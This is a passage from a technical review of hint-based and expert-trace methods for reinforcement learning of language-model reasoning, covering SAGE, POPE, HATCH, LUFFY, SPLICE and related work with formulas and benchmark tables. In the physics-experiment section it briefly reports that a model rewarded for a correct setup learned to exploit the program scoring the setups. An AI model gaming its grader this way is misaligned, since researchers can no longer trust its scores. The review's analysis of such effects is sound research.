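As in GHPO, the model first tries without a hint. If every attempt in the group fails, the model gets the least detailed plan, then increasingly detailed ones, until at least one attempt succeeds or it has tried the most detailed plan. The model writes new plans throughout training, so they can change as it improves.

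Liao and colleagues tried this on the 4,500 never-solved problems described earlier, where training without hints had improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct only slightly. The model averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks with new plans at a constant level of detail, and 59.2% with the adaptive levels. Plans written before training helped less. Using ten of these per problem instead of one added 0.9 points, but writing new plans during training was still 2.0 points better.

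The gains were smaller on an ordinary training set of 15,000 problems. The table also includes Scaf-GRPO, which uses hints written by a stronger model, in this case GPT-5.2.

| Model | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 21.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7% | 68.5% | 70.0% |

The stronger model's hints did not improve on plain GRPO. Liao and colleagues suggest that the hints revealed too much, since the model's outputs became less varied than with any other method. SAGE did better but took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on the Qwen2.5 model. A faster version sets the hints' level of detail based on the model's success rate in the previous pass and takes only 1.2 times as long. Its gains over GRPO were 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

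SAGE also reduced the share of problems for which the model never sampled a correct answer during training, from 40.2% to 30.0% for the Llama model. Correct answers sampled with a hint appear to count here, so the drop shows that more problems contributed to training, but not that the model could solve them without a hint.

Other methods use more general advice. According to *KnowRL*, a method called Guide has a stronger model such as GPT-4o write hints in ordinary language, and the original Scaf-GRPO used DeepSeek to write out relevant concepts. Qu and colleagues list NuRL, introduced in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), among the methods that turn expert data into subgoals, plans or abstractions. Xia and colleagues instead train a hint writer alongside the model that solves the problems. They reward the hint writer for hints that produce mixed groups and whose lessons are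 likely to carry over to unguided attempts.

These methods have multiplied quickly, and *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026; preprint, not yet peer reviewed) reviews them.

### Where the hints come from

Plain reinforcement learning needs only a final answer for the verifier to check. POPE, AdaBack, GHPO, QuestA and AdaPrefix-GRPO also need a worked solution to cut the prefix from. SAGE needs a worked solution too, but it doesn't need a stronger model to turn that solution into a hint. Guide and Scaf-GRPO need a stronger model to write the hints.

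A worked solution also often comes from a stronger model. POPE uses human solutions, but Beliaev's experiments used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than the ones he trained. Prefixes from correct solutions found by repeated sampling worked nearly as well, at 46.2% compared with 48.2%. But on a problem the model never solves, repeated sampling produces no correct solution to cut a prefix from.

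## Does the model still succeed when the hint is removed?

Training with a hint raises π(y | x, h), the probability that the model writes a correct solution y given the problem x and the hint h. At test time the model gets only the problem, so its score depends on π(y | x). Both probabilities come from the same parameters, so raising one often changes the other, but the training objective does not require π(y | x) to rise.

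If a hint states an intermediate value, the model may learn to copy that value and finish from there. Its success rate with the hint can then approach 100% even though it still cannot compute the value itself. *Off-Context GRPO* gives a toy example in which training with hints selects a policy that is useless on the original prompt.

Usually the model succeeds less often without the hint, but more often than it did before training. In the ten-step problem, suppose the trainer reveals the first five steps and the model learns to get each of the last five right 90% of the time. With the hint, it succeeds 59% of the time. Without it, the model still gets each of the first five steps right only 30% of the time, so p is 0.3^5 × 0.9^5, or about one in 700. That is 243 times the original rate, and it raises the chance of at least one success in 500 unguided rollouts from 0.3% to 51%.

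This calculation assumes that the model can use its new skill after writing the first five steps itself, although it practised the skill only after reading those steps in someone else's words.

Researchers may want the model to solve the training problem without the hint or to solve new problems, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model can memorize the answer to a training problem without learning anything general, or it can get better at new problems of moderate difficulty while its hardest training problems stay unsolved.

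### How guided practice might carry over

Qu and colleagues found that POPE, their method of training with solution prefixes, raised unguided scores on the training problems. Their explanation is that a model starting from the problem alone rarely writes a partial solution it can finish, and without any reward it cannot learn which partial solutions are useful. A prefix gives it a useful one, and reinforcement learning teaches it to finish from there. An unguided attempt then only has to reach a similar partial solution. When one does and succeeds, the reward also reinforces the early steps that led there.

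However, a person wrote the prefix, and the model might never write anything like it. Qu and colleagues argue that backtracking removes much of this difficulty. When a model reworks part of the prefix in a guided rollout, it also practises finishing from points closer to the original problem.

If the model in the ten-step example reworks steps four and five often enough to get them right 90% of the time, its unguided success rate rises from one in 700 to about one in 77. The model doesn't have to reproduce the prefix word for word. Qu and colleagues suggest that success depends on its internal representation of the solution so far, which may be similar for two different wordings of the same argument.

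### Telling the model not to look back

If this explanation is right, discouraging the model from revisiting the prefix should weaken the transfer. Qu and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction that accompanies the prefix. They told the model to use the partial solution silently and begin with the next new step, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in it.

With the modified instruction, the model solved more of the hard problems when it had the prefix, but its pass@32 on the same problems without the prefix was lower. A researcher who monitored only the reward earned with the prefix would therefore have chosen the wrong instruction.

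The result is good evidence that how a model uses a hint affects what it can later do without the hint. It is weaker evidence for the effect of backtracking in particular, because the instruction also forbade the model to restate the prefix at the start. Restated steps become part of the model's own output, so training reinforces them when the rollout is correct. That could help unguided attempts even if the model never backtracked. An instruction that let the model restate the prefix once at the start, but not return to it later, would separate the two effects.

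The modified instruction also made the guided problems easier, which may have produced more groups in which every answer was correct, and so fewer useful updates. The experiment used only one four-billion-parameter model, and the model's scores on these training problems don't show whether the instruction affects performance on new problems.

Qu and colleagues also compared the two trained models' unguided solutions to one problem. The model trained with the usual instruction used more of the ideas in the prefix, including its focus on the largest element of a set. Neither model used the geometric sequence, which was one of the criteria for the comparison. The example fits the explanation, but one problem can't show how often a model reuses ideas from the prefix.

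### Practising without the hint

The unguided copy of each hard problem in POPE's training set contributes nothing to training while all its rollouts fail. Once guided training has made success on the unguided copy likely enough, the model can learn from it directly through ordinary GRPO, including how to write the opening steps that the prefix used to supply.

In the ten-step example, this takes over at a success rate of about one in 700. Without the unguided copies, the model would keep improving the last five steps, but even if it perfected them, p would be only 0.3^5, or one in 412. The main POPE comparisons don't include a run on guided prompts alone, so they don't measure how much the mixing contributes. Methods that give a hint only after a failed group, such as GHPO and SAGE, also keep unguided attempts in training.

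### Choosing hints the model could do without

Some hints do the difficult step for the model. Xia and colleagues give the example of a problem in which the model fails to simplify an expression. Advice to try factoring suggests something it might have thought of by itself, while a hint that writes out the factors leaves it nothing to practise. They measure the difference with *hint reliance*:

ρ = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

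Reliance is zero if a solution is equally probable with and without the hint, and large if the model would hardly ever write it unaided. Let ρ_c be the average over correct guided solutions and p_h the guided success rate. Xia and colleagues prove that

ρ_c = log(p_h / p) + KL

where KL is the divergence between the correct solutions the model writes with the hint and those it writes without. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives

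p ≥ p_h e^(−ρ_c)

With a guided success rate of 50% and an average reliance of 3, the unguided success rate must be at least 2.5%. The bound applies to the model before the update, so it doesn't guarantee that training on the guided solutions will raise p.

The identity also shows that heavy reliance is unavoidable on the hardest problems. If p is one in 100,000 and a hint raises success to 50%, ρ_c is at least 10.8 whatever the hint contains. Reliance is still useful for choosing between hints to the same problem. Among hints that raise success equally, the one with the lowest reliance leads to solutions most like those the model would write on the rare occasions it succeeds without a hint.

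In training, a separate hint writer reads the problem, one of the model's failed attempts and a reference solution. It proposes several hints, and the software rejects any that reveal the answer or a key calculation. The model then attempts the problem with each remaining hint, and the hint earns a reward of

(chance of a mixed group) × e^(−ρ/T)

where T is a constant that sets how strongly reliance counts. The group with the best hint replaces the failed group in the update, and the rewards also train the hint writer.

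For this reward, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the number of tokens in the solution, so that long solutions don't look more dependent just because they are longer. The bound doesn't hold for this per-token value. A total reliance of 10.8 over 2,000 tokens is only 0.0054 per token, which can look like almost no reliance.

Xia and colleagues report that their method beats GRPO and earlier hint methods. Wang, Li and colleagues, a competing group, re-ran Xia's method for *Teach to Learn* (2026) on models with about 1, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. It beat GRPO by 0.35, 0.72 and 1.86 points, respectively, on the average of nine mathematics benchmarks. These gains are on new problems, so they don't show whether the models learned to solve the failed training problems without hints.

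### Fading the hints out

When the model fails every unaided attempt at a problem, those attempts produce no update, but the hinted version can keep producing groups with both correct and incorrect answers throughout training. Much of the total update can then come from attempts with hints. *Teach to Learn* calls this *hinted reward shift*. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B several hints per failed problem, its unaided accuracy rose faster at first than with one hint but later declined, while with one hint it kept improving.

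They also found that the gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly perpendicular, so to a first approximation, a small step along one neither helps nor harms the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The angle may partly reflect a difference between problems, because in such training the hinted attempts are on problems the model failed without a hint, while the unhinted gradient comes from other problems. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular.

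Their method, HATCH, begins with eight unaided attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, the same model reads the reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight attempts with each, which adds 32 rollouts. The trainer multiplies the advantages of the hinted attempts by a weight

β = κ u^γ, with a maximum of 1

Here u is a running estimate of the fraction of groups that are all wrong, counting only groups that are all wrong or mixed. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and γ, which is 5 in the main experiments, sets how sharply the weight β falls as u falls. With κ at 1, β is 0.59 when nine tenths of those groups are all wrong and 0.03 when half are. Hints therefore count most early in training, when unaided attempts teach the model little.

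The model also learns to write better hints, using rewards similar to those of Xia and colleagues. If the gradient for writing hints points partly against the gradient for solving problems, the trainer removes the opposing part. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on nine benchmarks without hints.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.58% |
| HATCH with a constant hint weight | 44.96% |
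| HATCH with a linearly falling weight | 48.25% |
| HATCH with a weight that falls exponentially in stages | 51.25% |
| HATCH without removing opposing gradients | 51.93% |
| HATCH | 53.76% |

With a constant weight, the model did worse than with no hints, even though the researchers tested the checkpoint with the best unaided validation score. But a constant weight isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, Xia and colleagues' method, which trains on only one hinted group per failed problem, reached 49.44% without this kind of fading. The damage may come from combining full weight with many hinted groups.

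Training the hint writer matters too. HATCH scored 50.16% without it and 48.80% with fixed hints from a larger model. HATCH's lead over GRPO also involves extra compute. On a failed problem, GRPO uses eight rollouts, while HATCH uses 40 plus the tokens for writing hints. The paper compares GPU-hours only with the method of Xia and colleagues, which took more to reach the same accuracy.

HATCH also improved unaided performance on the training problems. The share of problems on which the model's first eight attempts were all wrong fell faster than under GRPO or the method of Xia and colleagues. But eight failures are weak evidence that the model would never sample a correct answer, and the training set contained problems of all difficulties.

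The fading rule could hinder learning on the hardest problems, because β is the same for the whole batch. Suppose 20% of groups are still all wrong and 40% are mixed. Then u is one third and, with κ at 1, β is 0.004. The model then gets almost no benefit from hints on a problem it has never solved unaided, because it has improved on others. A separate β for each problem would avoid this.

### Deleting the hint before the update

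The trainer can also optimize π(y | x) directly. The model writes a solution with the hint in the prompt, and the trainer deletes the hint before computing the update, as if the model had written the solution unaided. The update direction is then ∇ log π(y | x) instead of ∇ log π(y | x, h).

The data is off-policy because the current model drew each token from its distribution conditioned on the hint, while the update applies to its distribution without the hint. A key token might have a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.01 without it, in which case guided samples would contain that token 90 times as often as unguided ones.

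The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x, h)

where π_old is the model that wrote the sample. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that the hint has to stay in the divisor, because that is the distribution the sample came from. For the key token above, the ratio is about 0.011.

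*Off-Context GRPO* uses this correction and calculates how it changes credit. If q is the guided success rate, the average ratio is p/q for correct guided solutions and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.5, a correct solution keeps on average only 0.2% of its credit, while the penalty for a wrong one doubles. The paper describes this as desirable because a success that depends on the hint should count for little and a failure despite the hint should count for more.

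For a problem the model never solves, the same property is a serious limitation. Take r(y) − q as the advantage of a solution with mark r(y), and average the corrected update over all guided solutions. The divisor cancels the probability of sampling each solution, which leaves

Σ π(y | x) (r(y) − q) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇p = p ∇ log p

The term with q vanishes because the average of ∇ log π is zero, as in the earlier calculation for rewards of −1. An exact correction therefore restores the factor of p that made unguided learning so slow. Guided sampling produces successes more often, but the correction reduces their weight to match. *Off-Context GRPO* notes that guided failures can still produce an update when p is close to zero. On average, though, they contribute q∇p to the update, which also shrinks with p.

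Practical algorithms apply the ratio to each token separately, so they don't follow this calculation exactly. Suppose a solution has one crucial token whose probability is 0.9 with the hint and 0.0001 without it, while the other tokens are equally probable either way. Training on a correct solution then reinforces the other tokens at full strength and the crucial one only about 1/9,000 as strongly. The model gets better at the parts it could already write and learns very little about the step that needed the hint.

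Leaving out the ratio removes this limit, but it amounts to training the model to imitate text it would rarely write without the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* reports that this uncorrected training is unstable. Both *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* and *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), which introduced the Guide method, start from the corrected ratio and then reshape it. The Guide paper also proves that a small Guide update improves the model more than a small GRPO update. But its formula for unsolved problems multiplies the extra gain by the unguided success rate, p, so the extra gain too disappears as p approaches zero.

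On ordinary benchmarks, *Off-Context GRPO* scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, methods that keep the hint in the update did worse than plain GRPO, but the corrected method still did better. Smaller models may be less able to carry over what they learn with a hint. On 595 problems with no success in 64 samples, the corrected method reached a pass@1 of 2.5% and a pass@16 of 10.0%, compared with 1.0% and 7.0% for plain GRPO, a difference of about 18 problems at 16 attempts.

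In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run Python code. After the model fails eight times, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer. Adding this procedure to GRPO raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.10% to 57.62%, and from 57.75% to 58.98% when the reward also discouraged unnecessary tool use. Neither comparison isolates the effect of deleting the hints from the update, because no version gives the model the same hints and leaves them in.

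### Five ways to supply the missing physics

All of these methods have reported gains once the hints are removed. But a small controlled experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Shan Yang, found no such benefit over plain reinforcement learning. Yang used physics problems, in which a model must first choose the governing principle and decide which effects matter. He calls this the problem's *setup*, and he supplied it in five ways to see whether the model would learn to produce it unaided.

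The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with up to 12,000 tokens per answer. The training set included 160 hard problems. The base model solved at most 16 of them, with eight attempts at each. Training lasted up to 60 updates, which covered each problem about twice. Yang ran plain training twice and each form of help once, then tested the trained models on 87 hard problems outside the training set. Plain training raised the average score on these problems from 0.16 to 0.26. The table compares each form of help with that result.

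| Form of help | Difference from plain training on new problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Full derivation by a teacher model | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Written setup | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on questions about the setup | score stayed at the base model's level | not given |
| Reward for a correct setup | not measurable | not given |

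The help did change what the model wrote during training. After it was fine-tuned on questions, for instance, the model opened 99% of its answers with questions, but it solved no more of the new problems than the base model. When it was rewarded for a correct setup, it learned to exploit the program that scored the setups, so Yang could not measure any effect on new problems.

According to Yang, the test could detect a gain about a third as large as that of plain training, or roughly 0.03. That is like going from never solving three of the 87 problems to always solving them. The method of Xia and colleagues led GRPO by 0.35 to 1.86 points, which would be too small to detect. The hint in the prompt could therefore have a small benefit that the test missed. The teacher derivations and written setups did worse than plain training by more than the intervals allow for, but with one run each, it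 is hard to know how much another run would differ.

Yang also tested whether learning from individual training problems transferred to similar ones. Each hard problem had a *twin*, a much easier text-only problem that uses the same physics and method in a different situation. Twins of the problems that the model had earned a reward on in the second half of plain training gained 0.096 more in average score than the other twins (interval 0.008 to 0.182). The corresponding difference on the training problems themselves was 0.186.

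Part of the gain on the twins came from the model answering before it ran out of tokens. On twins that the model finished both before and after training, the difference was −0.003, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.037. Adjusting for the base model's scores lowered the overall estimate from 0.096 to 0.077, with an interval that just includes zero. Yang chose both checks after seeing some of the data. So the experiment leaves open whether earning a reward on a hard problem taught the model physics it could use on the easier twin.

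The experiment is also much shorter than POPE's, which probably gave each hard problem about 500 rollouts with guidance and 500 without in the run that had no easy problems. Two visits may be enough for a model to start using a hint, but they leave little time for the next stage in Qu and colleagues' explanation, when unguided attempts begin to succeed and ordinary training reinforces them.

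## What happens when the model trains on expert solutions?

Putting a solution in the prompt is useful only if the model can later solve problems without one. Another option is to train the model on an *expert trace*, a full worked solution written by a person or a stronger model. This training makes the trace more probable given the problem alone.

The trace can come in before reinforcement learning, through *supervised fine-tuning*, or during it, as one more member of the group of rollouts. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the trace, given the problem and the tokens before it. For a trace y\*, the update is

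∇ log π(y\* | x) = the sum of ∇ log π(next token of y\* | x, earlier tokens of y\*)

The imitation gradient lacks the factor of p, the model's chance of solving the problem, that shrinks the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient, so the model can learn from a problem it has never solved. In the ten-step problem, one expert solution contains all ten steps. If imitation raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.6, p rises from six in a million to 0.6%. About one in 21 groups of eight samples then contains a correct answer, so training can continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

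As with prefixes, this calculation is optimistic because the model continues from its own steps at test time, and one mistake leads it to a state that isn't in the trace.

### An expert trace among the rollouts

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route with a method called LUFFY. Each group contains seven rollouts from the model and one correct trace from DeepSeek-R1. If all seven rollouts fail, the trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125. Any single success in a group of eight produces the same values when the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

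On a problem where p is zero, the gradient terms from the seven failures cancel out on average. That leaves 0.875 ∇ log π(y\* | x), which is the supervised fine-tuning update multiplied by a constant. The method is therefore weighted imitation on these problems, which plain reinforcement learning cannot use.

The expert trace gets less weight as the model improves. If c of the model's seven rollouts are correct, the trace's advantage is (7 − c)/8, which is 0.5 when three are correct and zero when all seven are. The weight depends on the model's success on each problem, so the model imitates the expert less on problems it solves more often.

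### Why unlikely tokens get lost

This account leaves out the importance ratio, which here is the model's probability for a token divided by the expert's. The expert's probability is usually unknown, because a person's proof has no token probabilities and an expert that is another model may split the text into different tokens.

Knowing the ratio would not help much. It is tiny where the expert's solution contains something new to the model, as it is when hints are deleted before the update, so an exact correction reintroduces the small factor that made learning slow.

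LUFFY sets the expert's probability to 1, so the ratio becomes π, the model's own probability for the token. The gradient of π is π ∇ log π, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of the weight it would have in imitation. Yan and colleagues found that performance with this version improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended up near that of plain reinforcement learning. Training reinforced the parts of the trace that were already likely under the model and neglected the rest, and the model's outputs quickly lost their variety.

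They therefore replaced π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

which changes the weight on ∇ log π to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². The table shows the resulting push on a token's *logit*, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability, before multiplying by the advantage.

| Token's current probability | Plain imitation | Ratio π | LUFFY's reshaped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
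| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

With the plain ratio, a token with probability 0.9 gets 90 times the push of a token with probability 0.001. After reshaping, the two get about the same push. The constant of 0.1 seems reasonable, since *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 when rerunning LUFFY as a baseline and also chose 0.1.

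But for very unlikely tokens, the reshaped push still shrinks in proportion to π. At π = 0.0001, it is a thousandth of the push in plain imitation. LUFFY's main run also used each trace only about 1.4 times on average, so the model has little chance of learning a truly unfamiliar idea that appears in a single trace. It has a better chance if the idea recurs across many traces.

### The 2025 results

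Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 traces. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and over three others that test science and general knowledge.

| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Imitation | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
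| Both at once, with a separate imitation term | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

The paper's main reported gains, more than six points on each set, are over earlier systems trained on other data. A fairer comparison is with the paper's own run of plain reinforcement learning, which LUFFY beat by 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 elsewhere. LUFFY also used only 59% as much GPU time as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, partly because models that had imitated the traces wrote very long answers.

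In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the case of unsolved problems, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hard subset of the data. The reward fell to zero under plain reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY. The reward is an average over the whole subset, so it doesn't show how many problems went from no successes to some. Its fall to zero also suggests that the model could solve a few of the problems at the start.

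Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, change the divisor instead. They average the source's probability with the model's own probability at the last sampling step, π_old:

ratio = 2π / (π_source + π_old)

At the start of an update, π equals π_old, so the ratio can't exceed 2, however improbable the token was under the source. Since π_source is unknown, the method estimates it as the average of π_old and a uniform distribution. Wherever the uniform part is negligible, the ratio then starts at about 4/3 for both likely and unlikely tokens, which makes the update close to ordinary imitation. The method also multiplies the advantage by (1 − π)^γ, where γ is a positive constant, to give more weight to tokens that are unlikely under the model.

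RL-PLUS averaged 53.4% on the same six mathematics benchmarks with the same base model, about three points more than LUFFY. Dong and colleagues list the same scores for LUFFY, imitation and plain reinforcement learning as the LUFFY paper does on every benchmark, so they probably did not run the methods side by side. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain reinforcement learning stayed at the base model's 17.2% and RL-PLUS reached 29.1%.

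An ablation supports the choice of divisor. Dividing by π_old alone gave 41.7%, worse than using no expert data, while RL-PLUS without its extra weight on unlikely tokens gave 50.9%. But the two ratios start out nearly the same for all but extremely rare tokens, so the formula does not readily explain the nine-point gap.

The evidence for RL-PLUS consists of benchmark averages and pass@k curves. Like LUFFY's main results, it doesn't isolate a set of zero-success problems.

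### Human solutions as targets

Qu and colleagues tested imitation on such a set, POPE's 256 hard problems, again with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One version imitated the full human solutions. The other imitated the prefixes that POPE uses, each followed by a correct completion that the model had written itself.

| Training on the 256 hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
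|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% |
| Imitating a prefix and the model's own completion | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% |

Imitating expert solutions helped the model a little on the problems it trained on and hurt it considerably on others. On AIME, the prefix version's pass@1 fell by ten points. The paper describes this version as staying close to the base model, which is true of pass@16 (77.62% compared with 77.29%).

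The prefix comparison is informative because both methods use the same human text, but one trains the model to reproduce it and the other only provides it as a hint. However, the methods may also differ in the amount of training, because the paper introduces both imitation baselines as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning but then discusses their scores as the effect of the fine-tuning. A separate appendix experiment applies reinforcement learning after the model has learned to imitate prefixes and completions. By then the model's outputs had lost much of their variety, which they never regained, and the run made virtually no more hard problems solvable than plain reinforcement learning did.

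There is no LUFFY score to compare, because Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on human solutions.

They attribute these failures to a mismatch in style. A competition proof presents a construction and verifies it, usually without the failed attempts or checks that led there. A reasoning model relies on writing out those attempts and checks. If it learns to write like the proof, it skips the work it needs to get from one step to the next. The prefix version scored higher, which fits this explanation, because it let the model write the second part of the target in its own way.

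According to Qu and colleagues, a model fine-tuned for many passes memorises the solutions and explores little afterwards, while a model fine-tuned for only a few becomes erratic and can't reliably write in either style. Their listed settings are three passes in batches of 128, or about six updates if each problem has one human solution. The drop on AIME after so little training looks more like erratic behaviour than memorisation.

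### Traces from a stronger reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1's traces include the searching and checking that human proofs omit, and imitating these traces gave much better results. In the LUFFY experiments, imitation alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's math score from 19.0% to 44.1%, almost as high as plain reinforcement learning did.

The LUFFY and POPE experiments differ in their starting models as well as in the source of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was weak at the start, and its answers grew towards the length of the traces as LUFFY trained it, so it had a new way of reasoning to learn. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in the POPE experiment, had already learned to reason at length. The physics experiment described earlier also used a model that could already do this, and there too a teacher model's derivations fell short of plain training. No experiment here separates the two explanations by giving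 one model both human proofs and machine traces of the same problems.

Training a model to imitate R1's math solutions can also harm its other skills. Dong and colleagues report that this training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on LeetCode programming problems from 22.8% to 8.3%, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it only to 21.1%.

### Repairing a trace where it stalls

Even a stronger model fails on some problems, and discarding its failures leaves only the problems it can already solve. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) repair the failures instead. Their method, SPLICE, uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model as the *demonstrator*, which writes the traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the *tutor*, which has a human reference solution.

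The tutor first breaks the reference solution into substeps. When the demonstrator finishes an attempt, the tutor checks it against the substeps. If the attempt is wrong, the software cuts the reasoning back to the last useful paragraph, inserts a hint there, and lets the demonstrator continue. The weakest hint only names the next goal, and the strongest carries out the one step where the demonstrator is stuck. Hints get stronger when the demonstrator stalls and weaker when it makes progress. The training data excludes the text that was cut, so the result reads as a single line of reasoning.

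The demonstrator often ignored hints at first. It either ended its reasoning or began the next paragraph with "Wait" and returned to its own approach. The tutor therefore rewrites each hint in the demonstrator's style. For 200 tokens after each hint, the software also blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and a list of words that signal a change of approach.

The process produced accepted traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 768 of them without any hint. Mahdavi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model used in POPE, on different sets of traces, with no reinforcement learning. They tested it on 90 recent AIME problems and on 45 olympiad proofs, with 32 attempts at each. Language models graded each proof attempt from 0 to 7.

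| Training traces | Number of traces | AIME 2024–2026 | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's unedited traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 of 1,440 |
| Only its unaided successes | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE traces without faulty ones | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Another stage of the software had garbled some of the faulty traces while shortening them. Removing these and a few others, 121 in all, made a clear difference to the best proofs. After this filtering, SPLICE led the unedited traces by 3.9 points on AIME (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and by 0.17 in mean proof score (0.09 to 0.27). It led the unaided successes by 0.11 in mean proof score, with an interval that just includes zero. SPLICE also had the advantage of more data in that second comparison, though the demonstrator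 had produced no more unaided successes to add.

Much of the student's ability probably came from the demonstrator's ordinary reasoning. Qu and colleagues measured the same student at 48.13% on AIME 2025 before any training, and it scored 60.0% after training on the unedited traces alone, although the two tests may have used different settings.

The hints made up about 4% of the training tokens but a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss, because the student assigned them very low probability. After training, the student wrote itself similar hints in 30.5% of proof attempts, and its continuations after those hints were more varied. Mahdavi and colleagues have not trained a version that excludes the hint tokens from the loss, so it is unclear whether writing hints improves the scores.

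A "failure" in this study means the demonstrator stalled once, and it may well have solved the same problem on another try. The results show that repaired traces make better training data, but they don't show whether those traces help a student with problems it never solves.

### Learning from hinted runs

In SPLICE, the target still comes from another model. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the whole target itself. The model works as a software agent that reads a report of a bug or a missing feature, explores the code and writes a patch that must pass the project's tests. One task can take nearly a hundred turns.

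The agent first tries each task without help. When a run fails, DeepSeek-V3 reads a shortened record of the run and the correct patch, then writes a two- or three-sentence hint. The agent starts again with the hint added to the report. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the agent on its successful runs, both hinted and unhinted, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.

After learning to imitate successful runs by Kimi-K2, Qwen2.5-72B solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks. Hinted training raised this to 51.2%, while the same procedure without hints raised it to 44.0%. GLM-4.5-Air rose from 35.2% to 42.0% with hints and to 38.0% without them. The differences were only 3.0 and 2.0 points at pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mostly makes the agent more reliable on tasks it could already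 solve sometimes.

The agent learned from the information in the correct patch rather than simply copying a more capable model, since DeepSeek-V3 performs worse than the agent on this benchmark.

Two other versions show why it matters who writes the text. In one, DeepSeek-V3 chose the best of several actions the agent proposed at each step. This solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks, but training Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting runs gave a score of only 45.8%. In the other, the agent got the hint partway through the run instead of at the start, and the score was 47.2%. Wang and colleagues argue that both versions produce runs that are less like what the agent would write on its own and therefore harder to learn from.

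Some hints supply facts that an agent could not work out by reasoning. In one published example, the requested new argument is called "suffixes" in the report, but the hint gives the name used in the real patch, "result_names". Learning from this run does not help an agent guess the name in a similar task.

### The same model as teacher and student

In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model attempts the problem without seeing the solution. A copy of the model reads the same attempt with the solution in its prompt and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. Mahdavi and colleagues cite this approach as an alternative in which the teacher, here the copy, sees the solution and no one edits the trace.

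An all-wrong group still yields an update, because the model's probabilities with and without the solution differ regardless of the verifier's marks. The model wrote the text itself, so foreign style is less of a problem. But the choice of distance matters for the same reason as the importance ratio. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.001 without the solution (the student) and 0.6 with it (the teacher), and only one other token is possible. Minimising the KL divergence from the teacher to the student raises the right token's logit with a gradient of 0.6. Minimising it in the other direction gives a gradient of only 0.007, because that gradient is multiplied by the student's own small probability.

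The teacher also has to give feedback on an attempt that may already have gone wrong, and that feedback is limited by how well the model can follow the solution. If the solution leaves out a step that the model can't reconstruct, the copy given the solution has little advantage over the copy without it.

### Where expert text runs out

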